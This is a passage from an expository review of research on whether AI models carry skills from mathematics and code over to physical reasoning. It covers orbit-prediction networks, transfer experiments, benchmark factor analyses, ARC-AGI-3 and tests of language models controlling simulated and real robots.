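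This still did not produce Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. Newtonian physics needs much less history. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, the next position $\mathbf r_{t+1}$ follows approximately from the last two:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

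The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third, the effect of gravity, bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions can compute the first two terms by simple arithmetic but has to learn the third. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted the network to the last two positions and used linear probes to see which quantities it now represented.

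| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force of gravity, $R^2$ | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Accuracy of long predictions | Lower | Higher |

In the last row, the network with the Kepler-like model predicted better because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out errors. Someone choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would pick the one with less information about gravity, even though that information would be more useful if, say, a second star passed through the system.

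The reply also has limits. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time around a star whose mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. The evidence for a Newtonian network also comes from probes of its activity, not from success at a new task, where the original network had failed. And the researchers limited the history to two positions because they already knew what Newton's laws require. The assumption that the near future depends mainly on the recent past is very general, but someone studying an unknown system would not know in advance how much history to allow.

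Other work supports the view that the outcome depends on the design and the training task. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained transformers on oscillators, such as a weight bouncing on a spring, and found that they used the matrix exponential, a standard method for calculating how position and velocity change over time. When the researchers edited the network's internal version of the matrix exponential, the predictions changed as the method implies they should. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a theoretical remedy for merged states. It adds a second training goal, which is to predict the network's next internal state from its current one and the next token. If a network meets both goals perfectly, each internal state must contain all the past information that matters for the future. The proof works backwards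 from the end of the sequence. The second-to-last state is enough to predict the last token, and any earlier state is enough to generate the next token and the next state, and therefore the rest of the sequence.

The experiments show that a network can predict accurately without learning a model that carries over to new problems. The model it learns depends on how it receives the data, how much history it can use and what its training rewards. The experiments don't show that transformers cannot learn physical laws, or that text and other sequences are the wrong kind of data.

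### From small networks to frontier models

Today's leading language models are larger than the orbit network, and their training text includes Newton's laws. They can also write down a hypothesis, test it and change it, whereas the small networks learned only by adjusting their parameters to improve predictions. Failures of the small networks are therefore a reason to test the large models, but they don't show how the large models will do.

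Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting the sun, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law, though the formulas it produced were simpler than before. The test covered only five solar systems and seems to have given the models little information. In the paper's printed example, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5% between the first observation and the last, which makes an inverse-square law hard to tell from many others. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics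 "there seems to be a long way to go".

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested newer models in worlds with invented physics, as ARIA did with Albert. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), eleven language models investigated 22 simulated worlds with features such as invisible particles and forces that vary over time. A model could release particles anywhere, observe their paths, and have a program fit the numbers in its equations. To pass, it had to predict new paths with an error below 10% and give an explanation that another language model scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 22% on a single attempt and 36% within five.

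The gap between predicting and explaining appeared here too. GPT-5.5 had about a fifth of Claude's prediction error, but its explanations were no better. Beyond four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as unseen matter or an extra dimension. But these scores are weak evidence of a lasting limit, since GPT-5.4, the previous version, had passed fewer than 1% of the worlds on a single attempt.

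*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models would discover a physical law without being told to look for one. The researchers put 12 models in simulated rooms, 14 of which had one altered law, and invited them to explore. The models could push and throw objects and build simple instruments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

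The scoring required each report to state the law's exact conditions and support every claim with recorded experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra nearly always had evidence for what it reported but often described only part of the law. It also tended to stop after about 40 turns, and raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference.

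Some of the failures came from not following up a surprise. In one room, a constant force drove a red ball north, but any push or throw briefly switched the force off. While holding a blue ball, GPT-6 Astra saw the red one start to move. It put off the collision test it had planned and worked out the rule by timing the delay. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

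## Experiments and statistics on transfer from mathematics and code

When Gemini fails to account for a restarting ball, nobody can tell which part of its training caused the error, because companies train such models on mathematics, code, pictures and much else at once. To find out whether one skill brings another, researchers need comparisons that separate the two. Some train a model on mathematics or code alone and then test it on other tasks. Others build the same robot controller around many different models, or check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the rest.

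### Training on one skill and testing others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models that anyone can download. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as coding, science exams and planning) and "non-reasoning" tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. For each group $g$ they worked out the average relative gain $\Delta R_g$ over the model that the developers had started from, so a rise from 40 to 50 counts as 25%. Their *transferability index* compares this with the gain in mathematics:

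$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain elsewhere was half the gain in mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse elsewhere.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains to other domains, but this is mainly true of non-reasoning tasks. For other reasoning tasks, the index is positive for 14 of the 15 models they report. On non-reasoning tasks, it is negative for all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), ranging from −3 to −166, and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning, reaching 105. But the two groups had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models began as raw base models, whereas seven of the other nine had already learned to follow instructions and so had more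 skill to lose.

Huan and colleagues removed this difference in a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Another wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

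| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Timing of everyday events (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
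| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies ended up about equally good at competition mathematics, but one improved at programming and the other got worse. So we can't tell from a high mathematics score alone what else a model can do. On the non-reasoning tasks, the index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for supervised fine-tuning.

The index for other reasoning is less reliable. The paper reports +80 for reinforcement learning and +69 for supervised fine-tuning, but calculating the index from its test scores gives about +84 and +86. Most of the gain comes from the planning test. The base model answered only 10.7% of the multiple-choice questions on that test correctly, probably fewer than it would have by guessing, so much of the improvement may just be learning to give an answer in the expected form. Without the planning test, the index falls to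 about 15 for reinforcement learning and roughly zero for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the harm from supervised fine-tuning may also be due to the form of the answers. The supervised copy scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where guessing should get about half the questions right, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable answer.

MC-TACO is the test in the table closest to everyday physical life. Its questions cover such things as whether a holiday takes longer than a walk. The mathematics problems presumably contained very little about holidays, so the reinforcement-learning copy probably got better at using knowledge it already had rather than learning new facts about everyday life.

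Huan and colleagues traced the difference between the copies to how far training had moved each one from the original model. On a puzzle about weights, the supervised copy's answer contained 390 tokens that the original model ranked differently, compared with 15 for the reinforcement-learning copy. On a request for a resignation email, the figures were 158 and 14, and the supervised copy's changes included many stray uses of "Wait" and "Hmm", apparently habits from mathematics. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, the important factor is whether a model learns from its own attempts or from another model's text, not the use of reinforcement learning as such.

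### Training on code, causes and geometry

Code is closer than mathematics to the algorithmic skill that is claimed to transfer. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier findings that training on code improves reasoning even on tasks unrelated to programming. The usual explanation is that code is consistent, has little ambiguity and builds large things out of small ones. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains of 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry for models that trained by reinforcement learning on algorithmic puzzles and saw neither subject during that training. When models trained on games, scores levelled off early, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning visual and spatial reasoning from text.

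Other results are less consistent. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on code improved an instruction-tuned model's scores on most tests outside coding, but it made a base model's output so rigid that answers were often hard to extract. Training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often reduced coding scores, whereas the copy that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained 11 points on coding. Transfer depends on the training material as well as the method. *Math for AI*, a 2024 conference paper, found that further training on large amounts of mathematical text helped with other kinds of reasoning, but that fine-tuning on benchmark-style problems did not help much.

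All of this is transfer from one kind of written problem to another. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) moves a little closer to physical questions. The researchers wrote small causal systems as programs, gave the variables nonsense names, and trained a language model to answer questions about them. The model also improved on medical systems, in both code and plain language, and on problems written by other people. This is good evidence that a skill learned from code can carry over to new subject matter. However, a program for the machine with two lamps would state which lamp controls the other. Such training can therefore teach a model to work out what an intervention would do, but not to discover causes that nobody has written down.

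*Euclid's Gift* (2025) similarly trained *vision-language models*, which take in images as well as text, on geometry problems and then gave them four tests of spatial reasoning without further training. One of these, VSI-Bench, asks about sizes and distances in filmed rooms. According to the paper, the geometry problems taught the models perspective and how to estimate size. But a model that can estimate how far away a chair is might still be unable to steer a gripper to it.

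### Putting different models into the same robot

To test that, researchers can convert many vision-language models into robot controllers, called *vision-language-action models*, in the same way and see whether the more capable models make better controllers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLM4VLA* with 24 models, some of them versions of the same original with extra training. They added a small network, less than 1% of the total size, that turns each model's internal activity into movements of a robot arm. They then trained the whole system to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Every controller received one camera image and a written instruction, but no data on touch or the arm's position.

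They tested the controllers in three simulators. In Calvin, a controller attempts up to five tasks in a row. SimplerEnv has simple tasks, such as picking up a carrot or stacking cubes, and Libero has longer tasks on a tabletop. The table gives results for four of the nine original models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv, success rate | Libero, success rate |
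|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Earlier training on images and text helped a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues started Qwen2.5-VL-7B from random parameters and trained it only on the robot recordings, it completed 1.77 tasks in Calvin, compared with 4.06 for the pretrained version, and its success rate in SimplerEnv fell from 47% to 18%. Two other models' scores fell by at least as large a proportion. This is direct transfer from digital data to movement, though only in simulation, and it does not show which part of the earlier training was responsible.

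But models that were better at answering questions were not reliably better controllers. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's general ability, mostly an average over standard tests of images, text and reasoning, with its results in the simulators. The correlation was 0.84 in Calvin, −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. With nine models, neither negative figure is distinguishable from zero. The measure of ability was also rough, because Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models were scored on different tests from the Qwen models, and the researchers lowered those three models' scores to compensate. Among the Qwen3-VL models, which give a cleaner comparison, the version with 31 billion parameters did no better than the one with 2 billion in any of the three simulators.

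Each SimplerEnv result comes from 96 attempts, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Some of the differences between models are therefore probably due to chance.

Vision seems to be the weak point. When Zhang and colleagues froze the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B during robot training, its SimplerEnv score fell from 47% to 26%. Freezing the table that turns words into numbers made almost no difference. They conclude that vision, rather than language, is the bottleneck, but they did not freeze the large network that combines words and images, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant.

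A further experiment supports the part about vision. The drop might have occurred because the models had seen few simulated scenes, so the researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a robot's movements from real photographs, and then built a controller whose image-processing part stayed fixed. The controller succeeded 46% of the time if that part had been free to change during the photograph training, and 28% if it had not. Closing a gripper around a spoon apparently takes different visual information from recognising the spoon well enough to talk about it.

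Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *From Intention to Execution*. They ran several controllers on 50 simulated tasks and counted how often the gripper moved close to the right object, how often it grasped the object, and how often it finished the task. For one version of π0, a leading controller, the figures were 85%, 54% and 30%. On the simplest tasks, it approached the right object 99% of the time but succeeded only 48% of the time. So the controller usually picks the right target but often fails to grasp it or finish the task. Its understanding was also limited, since it went to the right object only 39% of the time when the instruction required common sense and the scene contained distracting objects.

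These models were small, and every robot was simulated. The recipe in *VLM4VLA* also makes a model produce movements directly, without first reasoning in words or writing a program, so its results provide little evidence about a large language model that controls a robot through such reasoning or programs.

### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a *general factor*, a single score for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation across all the tests. If there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the share that one score can account for is

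$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first principal component explains 10% of the variance in scores on ten unrelated tests, and 76% if the ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.73. For people, it usually explains 40 to 50%.

Language models have a larger general factor than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% among 156 models on 10 tests. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category and only slightly lower, 0.68, for benchmarks from different categories.

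It is tempting to read this as proof that mathematics, coding and everything else draw on one underlying ability, in which case a model that got better at algorithms would get better at the rest. But the same pattern can arise without any transfer. Suppose two companies each release a model every year, with these scores:

| Year | Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 20 | 30 |
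| 2023 | B | 30 | 20 |
| 2024 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2024 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 2025 | F | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.92, so one factor accounts for 96% of the variation. Yet in every year, the model better at mathematics was worse at coding. The factor exists because both companies worked on both skills, and it would look the same if they had used separate training data and teams for each.

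Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two explanations of the general factor "deep" and "contingent". If the factor is deep, a developer can only raise one underlying ability, which improves every skill together. If it is contingent, the developer has to invest in each skill separately, and does so because customers want them all. Epoch AI's data give a slight hint in favour of the second explanation. One component accounted for about half the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at long computer tasks from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the computer-task extreme were all versions of Claude, which Anthropic had trained with a focus on coding, hence "Claudiness". One of the tests on which such models did relatively badly, VPCT, asks for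 predictions about simple physical scenes. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise, so this is only a hint that a model can be good at computer work without being equally good at intuitive physics.

The size of the factor also depends on the choice of tests and models. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors where Ilić and Gignac found one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the factor's share of the variance at 90% for 19 models on five tests. Within separate periods, on four tests, the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% from late 2024, which Krakauer takes as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. But the last period contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would give roughly 60% on average. A correlation of 0.04 between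 a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge is more interesting, although it too comes from few models.

Ilić and Gignac hesitate to call their factor intelligence, since a model may do well because its training covered the material. Its scores would then be more like school exam results than a measure of how it handles unfamiliar problems. Their 12 written tests also contained nothing spatial, visual or physical, so they cannot show whether physical skill belongs to the factor.

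### How long a task AI can manage in each domain

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in a way that makes different domains easier to compare. A model's *time horizon* $h$ is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. For a task of length $t$, METR fits the chance of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

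On its software tasks, $\beta$ is about 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied this method to existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. METR measured Tesla's self-driving software differently, by the average time between failures, which took about 20 months to double. If software horizons double every four months, they grow 32-fold in the time it takes the driving figure to double.

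AI time horizons on software tasks have since exceeded what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR (2026) added tasks in January and again found that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By comparison, GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. METR still expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude between domains.

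The driving figure is poor evidence against direct transfer, because a car's driving software is a separate system that was never trained to prove theorems. The figure is more relevant to indirect transfer. By mid-2025, years of fast progress in software had not made self-driving improve nearly as fast, but AI systems were doing much less research then than they do now.

Computer use is a better test of direct transfer, since the same language models write programs and click on buttons. METR cites a finding from one computer-use benchmark that 75% of failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. The models often seem to have selected the right action but missed the target, like the robots that approach the right spoon and fail to pick it up. Inaccurate clicking cannot be the whole explanation, because models also did badly on a benchmark that let them read a web page's structure directly.

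METR's comparison has the same gap as the factor analyses, since every domain in it except driving is digital. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either.

### Where the results conflict

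The factor analyses suggest that a model's general score should predict almost anything, yet it predicted nothing in two of the three robot simulators. Plausibly, the general factor covers the skills that companies train and test together, and controlling a robot arm was not one of them. It seems less likely that Zhang and colleagues compared models that were too similar, because Kosmos-2 dates from 2023 and the Qwen3-VL models from 2025. On most written benchmarks, a gap of two years would give the newer models much higher scores, but Kosmos-2 had the highest score in SimplerEnv.

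The training experiments and the robot experiments conflict more directly. *Euclid's Gift* found that training on geometry improves spatial reasoning on VSI-Bench. Zhang and colleagues tested whether better spatial reasoning makes a better robot controller. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about sizes and distances, which raised its VSI-Bench results by about 15%, and then converted it into a controller. It completed 3.85 tasks in Calvin, compared with 3.86 without the extra training. Training on questions about real robot recordings raised performance on such questions by 60%, but the resulting controller completed only 3.76 tasks. None of the seven kinds of extra training produced a better controller, and most made it slightly worse.

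Skills spread among written tasks, at least when a model learns from its own attempts, and training on images and text gives a robot controller a much better start. Better answers to questions about space have not led to better movement, at least in small models that learn by imitation. The most direct test of the transfer claim would be to put a model into a robot both before and after training it on mathematics or code, but none of these studies did this. The test would not be hard to run, because *Euclid's Gift* already has vision-language models from before and after geometry training, and the recipe in *VLM4VLA* could turn both into controllers. Any consistent difference between the controllers would then come from the geometry training.

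## Tests of language models in unfamiliar games and robot bodies

Outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model such as GPT-6 Astra to find out what its practice on code contributed, but they can change how much of a task it has to do for itself. For example, an experimenter can give the model a ready-made walking program, a pointer that measures distance, or a hint about where to hold a pot. If the model then does much better, the improvement shows which of the four demands of a physical task (method, a model of the domain, feedback and motor skill) it had been failing to meet.

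### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games from ARC Prize, an organisation that François Chollet co-founded. The games test method and the ability to build a model of a new domain, without requiring motor skill. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. In the game s5i5, for example, the screen shows coloured mechanisms that can lengthen, shorten and turn. Selecting one point lengthens one mechanism, and selecting another point shortens a different one. A player has to discover these controls by trying them and then find a sequence of changes that completes the level.

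The benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions the player takes, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To get a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is tougher to match than a typical player's performance because it leaves out the people who gave up.

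ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on the program that connected it to the games. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. In the provider's setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and summaries replace the older parts of long conversations. The table gives scores and total costs for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

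| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The model and the games were the same in both columns, so the gap of at least 36 points must come from what the model could remember. Astra could evidently work out the rules, but in the standard setup it often failed to write down enough to keep using them. Astra was still expensive compared with the human players, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 for each game they attempted.

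In the provider's setup at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration than a person.

Astra's notes show that it invented a shorthand for each game. In s5i5, for example, it wrote a plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. In another setup, where it could run its own code, it wrote programs that simulated the games. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

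That is forming and testing hypotheses in a fairly strict sense. Within these games Astra had a world model and a means of testing it, as the necessity claim requires, although the games' world had no physics. But the same model usually missed the altered physical law in the simulated rooms that Yang, Wang and colleagues built. One likely reason is that a game moves on to the next level when the player has understood enough, whereas nothing in the rooms indicated that there was still something to find. It may also matter that a player can win a game without stating its rules exactly.

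### What a turn-based game leaves out

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and have fixed goals. This makes them much easier to learn. One try is enough to learn what a control in s5i5 does, because it will do the same thing next time. But if a robot's gripper holds a wet glass seven times in ten, estimating that rate with a standard error of ten percentage points takes about 20 attempts, and a standard error of five points takes more than 80. Some of those attempts will break the glass, which can't be reset like a game.

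A game also stays still between moves, so Astra can think for a minute before each one without losing anything, and it never has to correct a movement halfway through. Every object has exact coordinates on the screen, so the model doesn't have to judge from a camera image whether a cup is 40 or 45 centimetres away. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore strong evidence about a model's method but very weak evidence about its ability to handle objects.

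### Lending a model the controls of a robot

In 2025, language models did badly even at errands that required hardly any motor skill. Butter-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, put them in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner. The models had to find the package that probably held the butter, notice when the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until that person had taken it. The best model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Because the vacuum's own software did the driving, the failures were mostly in spatial reasoning, planning and understanding people.

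*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Anthropic, varied how much of the work the robot's own software did. It tested twelve models, with Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 among the newest. The tests took place in simulators, except for some trials with a real four-legged robot.

| What the model did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chose the motor commands of a legged robot step by step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a four-legged robot balanced but could not make it stand up |
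| Moved the gripper of a robot arm step by step | Models completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Wrote a program to run the motors | The best programs balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Trained a neural network to run the motors | The stronger models got the four-legged robot to stand |
| Steered a ready-made walking controller | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
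| Supervised a ready-made arm controller | Models completed far more kitchen tasks than by moving the gripper themselves |

None of the models ever got the humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position.

Slowness does not explain the language models' failures with legged robots. Controlling one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and a language model produces one every few seconds, but Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model was thinking. Extra reasoning also made little difference to most models. Since method was apparently not the main obstacle either, the remaining explanations are poor motor skill and an insufficiently precise model of how the body moves.

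The third row comes closest to testing the transfer claim, because writing a program to control a robot turns coding skill directly into movement. This works when the physics is simple enough to capture in a short program. Newer models are also better at improving their programs. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like task that could not have been in any model's training data. Old and new models did about equally well on their first attempts, but the newer ones did better on later attempts because they changed their approach in response to what went wrong. The programmer's method of testing and revising therefore carried over to a physical task, in a simulator that allowed unlimited resets.

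Training a neural network is a small-scale case of indirect transfer. On the simpler tasks, nearly all models did worse when they trained a network than when they wrote a program. Training required them to decide what to reward, set up the practice environment and wait longer for each result. But the study limited these sessions to four hours and the networks to 200,000 parameters, so the results are weak evidence about what a model could do with a robotics company's resources.

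### What a pointer and a compass can fix

Some of the models' apparent clumsiness came from trouble locating things. Berman and colleagues gave the models a small cross that they could move around the gripper's camera image to learn what was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. For the walking robot, a compass reading helped more reliably than any other aid. Depth maps contain more information than the cross but hardly helped, apparently because one definite number was more useful to the models than a richer picture.

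Claude Opus 4.6 made a different kind of error when steering a real four-legged robot through an office with a crosshair drawn on the camera image. It recognised a small trash can ahead, reasoned that the can was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres. The walking controller worked, but Claude did not adequately account for how much space the robot's body took up. No model completed a full loop of the office.

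A language model supervising MolmoAct, the vision-language-action model that controlled the arm, also had to judge when to leave it alone. On the 40 standard kitchen tasks, MolmoAct did better by itself than under the supervision of any language model. Mythos Preview interfered too often, overruling movements that would have succeeded. But Berman and colleagues also devised three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its 36 attempts at them. General ability therefore helped on tasks that MolmoAct's training had not prepared it for.

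By September, a stronger model given ready-made skills could carry out a much longer errand than those in Butter-Bench. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a humanoid robot and a library of skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up and opening a drawer. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered up the coffee bags, threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice, and fetched medicine from a place it remembered. These demonstrations come without success rates, but they show that method and everyday knowledge can carry over to a real room when the movement skills are supplied.

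### Astra at the gripper

Models that get less help also improved with GPT-6 Astra. Unlike earlier language models, it seems good at specifying exactly where a gripper should go (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In the demonstration that drew attention to this ability, Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, improving over five attempts. Astra gives the position of the gripper, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics works out how the joints must bend to put it there.

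机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports two tests on real robot arms. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Both tasks require much the same knowledge and the same method of finding the object, picking it up and putting it down in the right place, but the puzzle tolerates less error. A block can land two centimetres off and still be in the bowl, while the puzzle piece needs fine control after it touches the board. When someone had Astra control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds because the model could not respond fast enough.

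Progress since then has been quick. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. Over 480 attempts, that difference is too large to be explained by chance. The new model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. No earlier model had unfolded the shirt in 143 attempts. Soft objects are hard to handle because their shape changes with every touch.

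新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a comparison of four leading language models with a controller trained for robots, run in a simulated robot arena called RoboColiseum. The language models were clearly better at following instructions and judging spatial relations, but all four were worse at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to take the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands.

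The hint contained no motor skill, so the model already had enough. The model may have learned how people carry pots, which is common enough in text, but not used that knowledge when it chose a grip. This seems more likely than 新智元's conclusion that language models lack physical common sense.

When the researchers withheld reports on how far each movement had missed its target, the success rate on instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Without a record of its earlier actions, the system completed two of four block-sorting layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept trying to place it in the same unsuccessful way. As in ARC-AGI-3, a system with no record of a failed attempt cannot learn from it.

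### A humanoid run by coding agents

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested language models as coding agents controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the files it wrote, including notes and code. It then made ten attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The test therefore covers all four demands, and the practice attempts make it partly a test of learning from feedback.

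GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor belt. In every attempt at the walking task, every model got the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six.

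All the models had a perfect record at walking, but this probably reflects the controls they had more than their skill, since a few months earlier no model in Anthropic's study could get the same type of humanoid to its feet. The piano and the abacus require the model to work out an answer and then touch rigid objects that stay in place. The models did much worse at household chores. They put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, though all of them very likely knew that laundry goes there.

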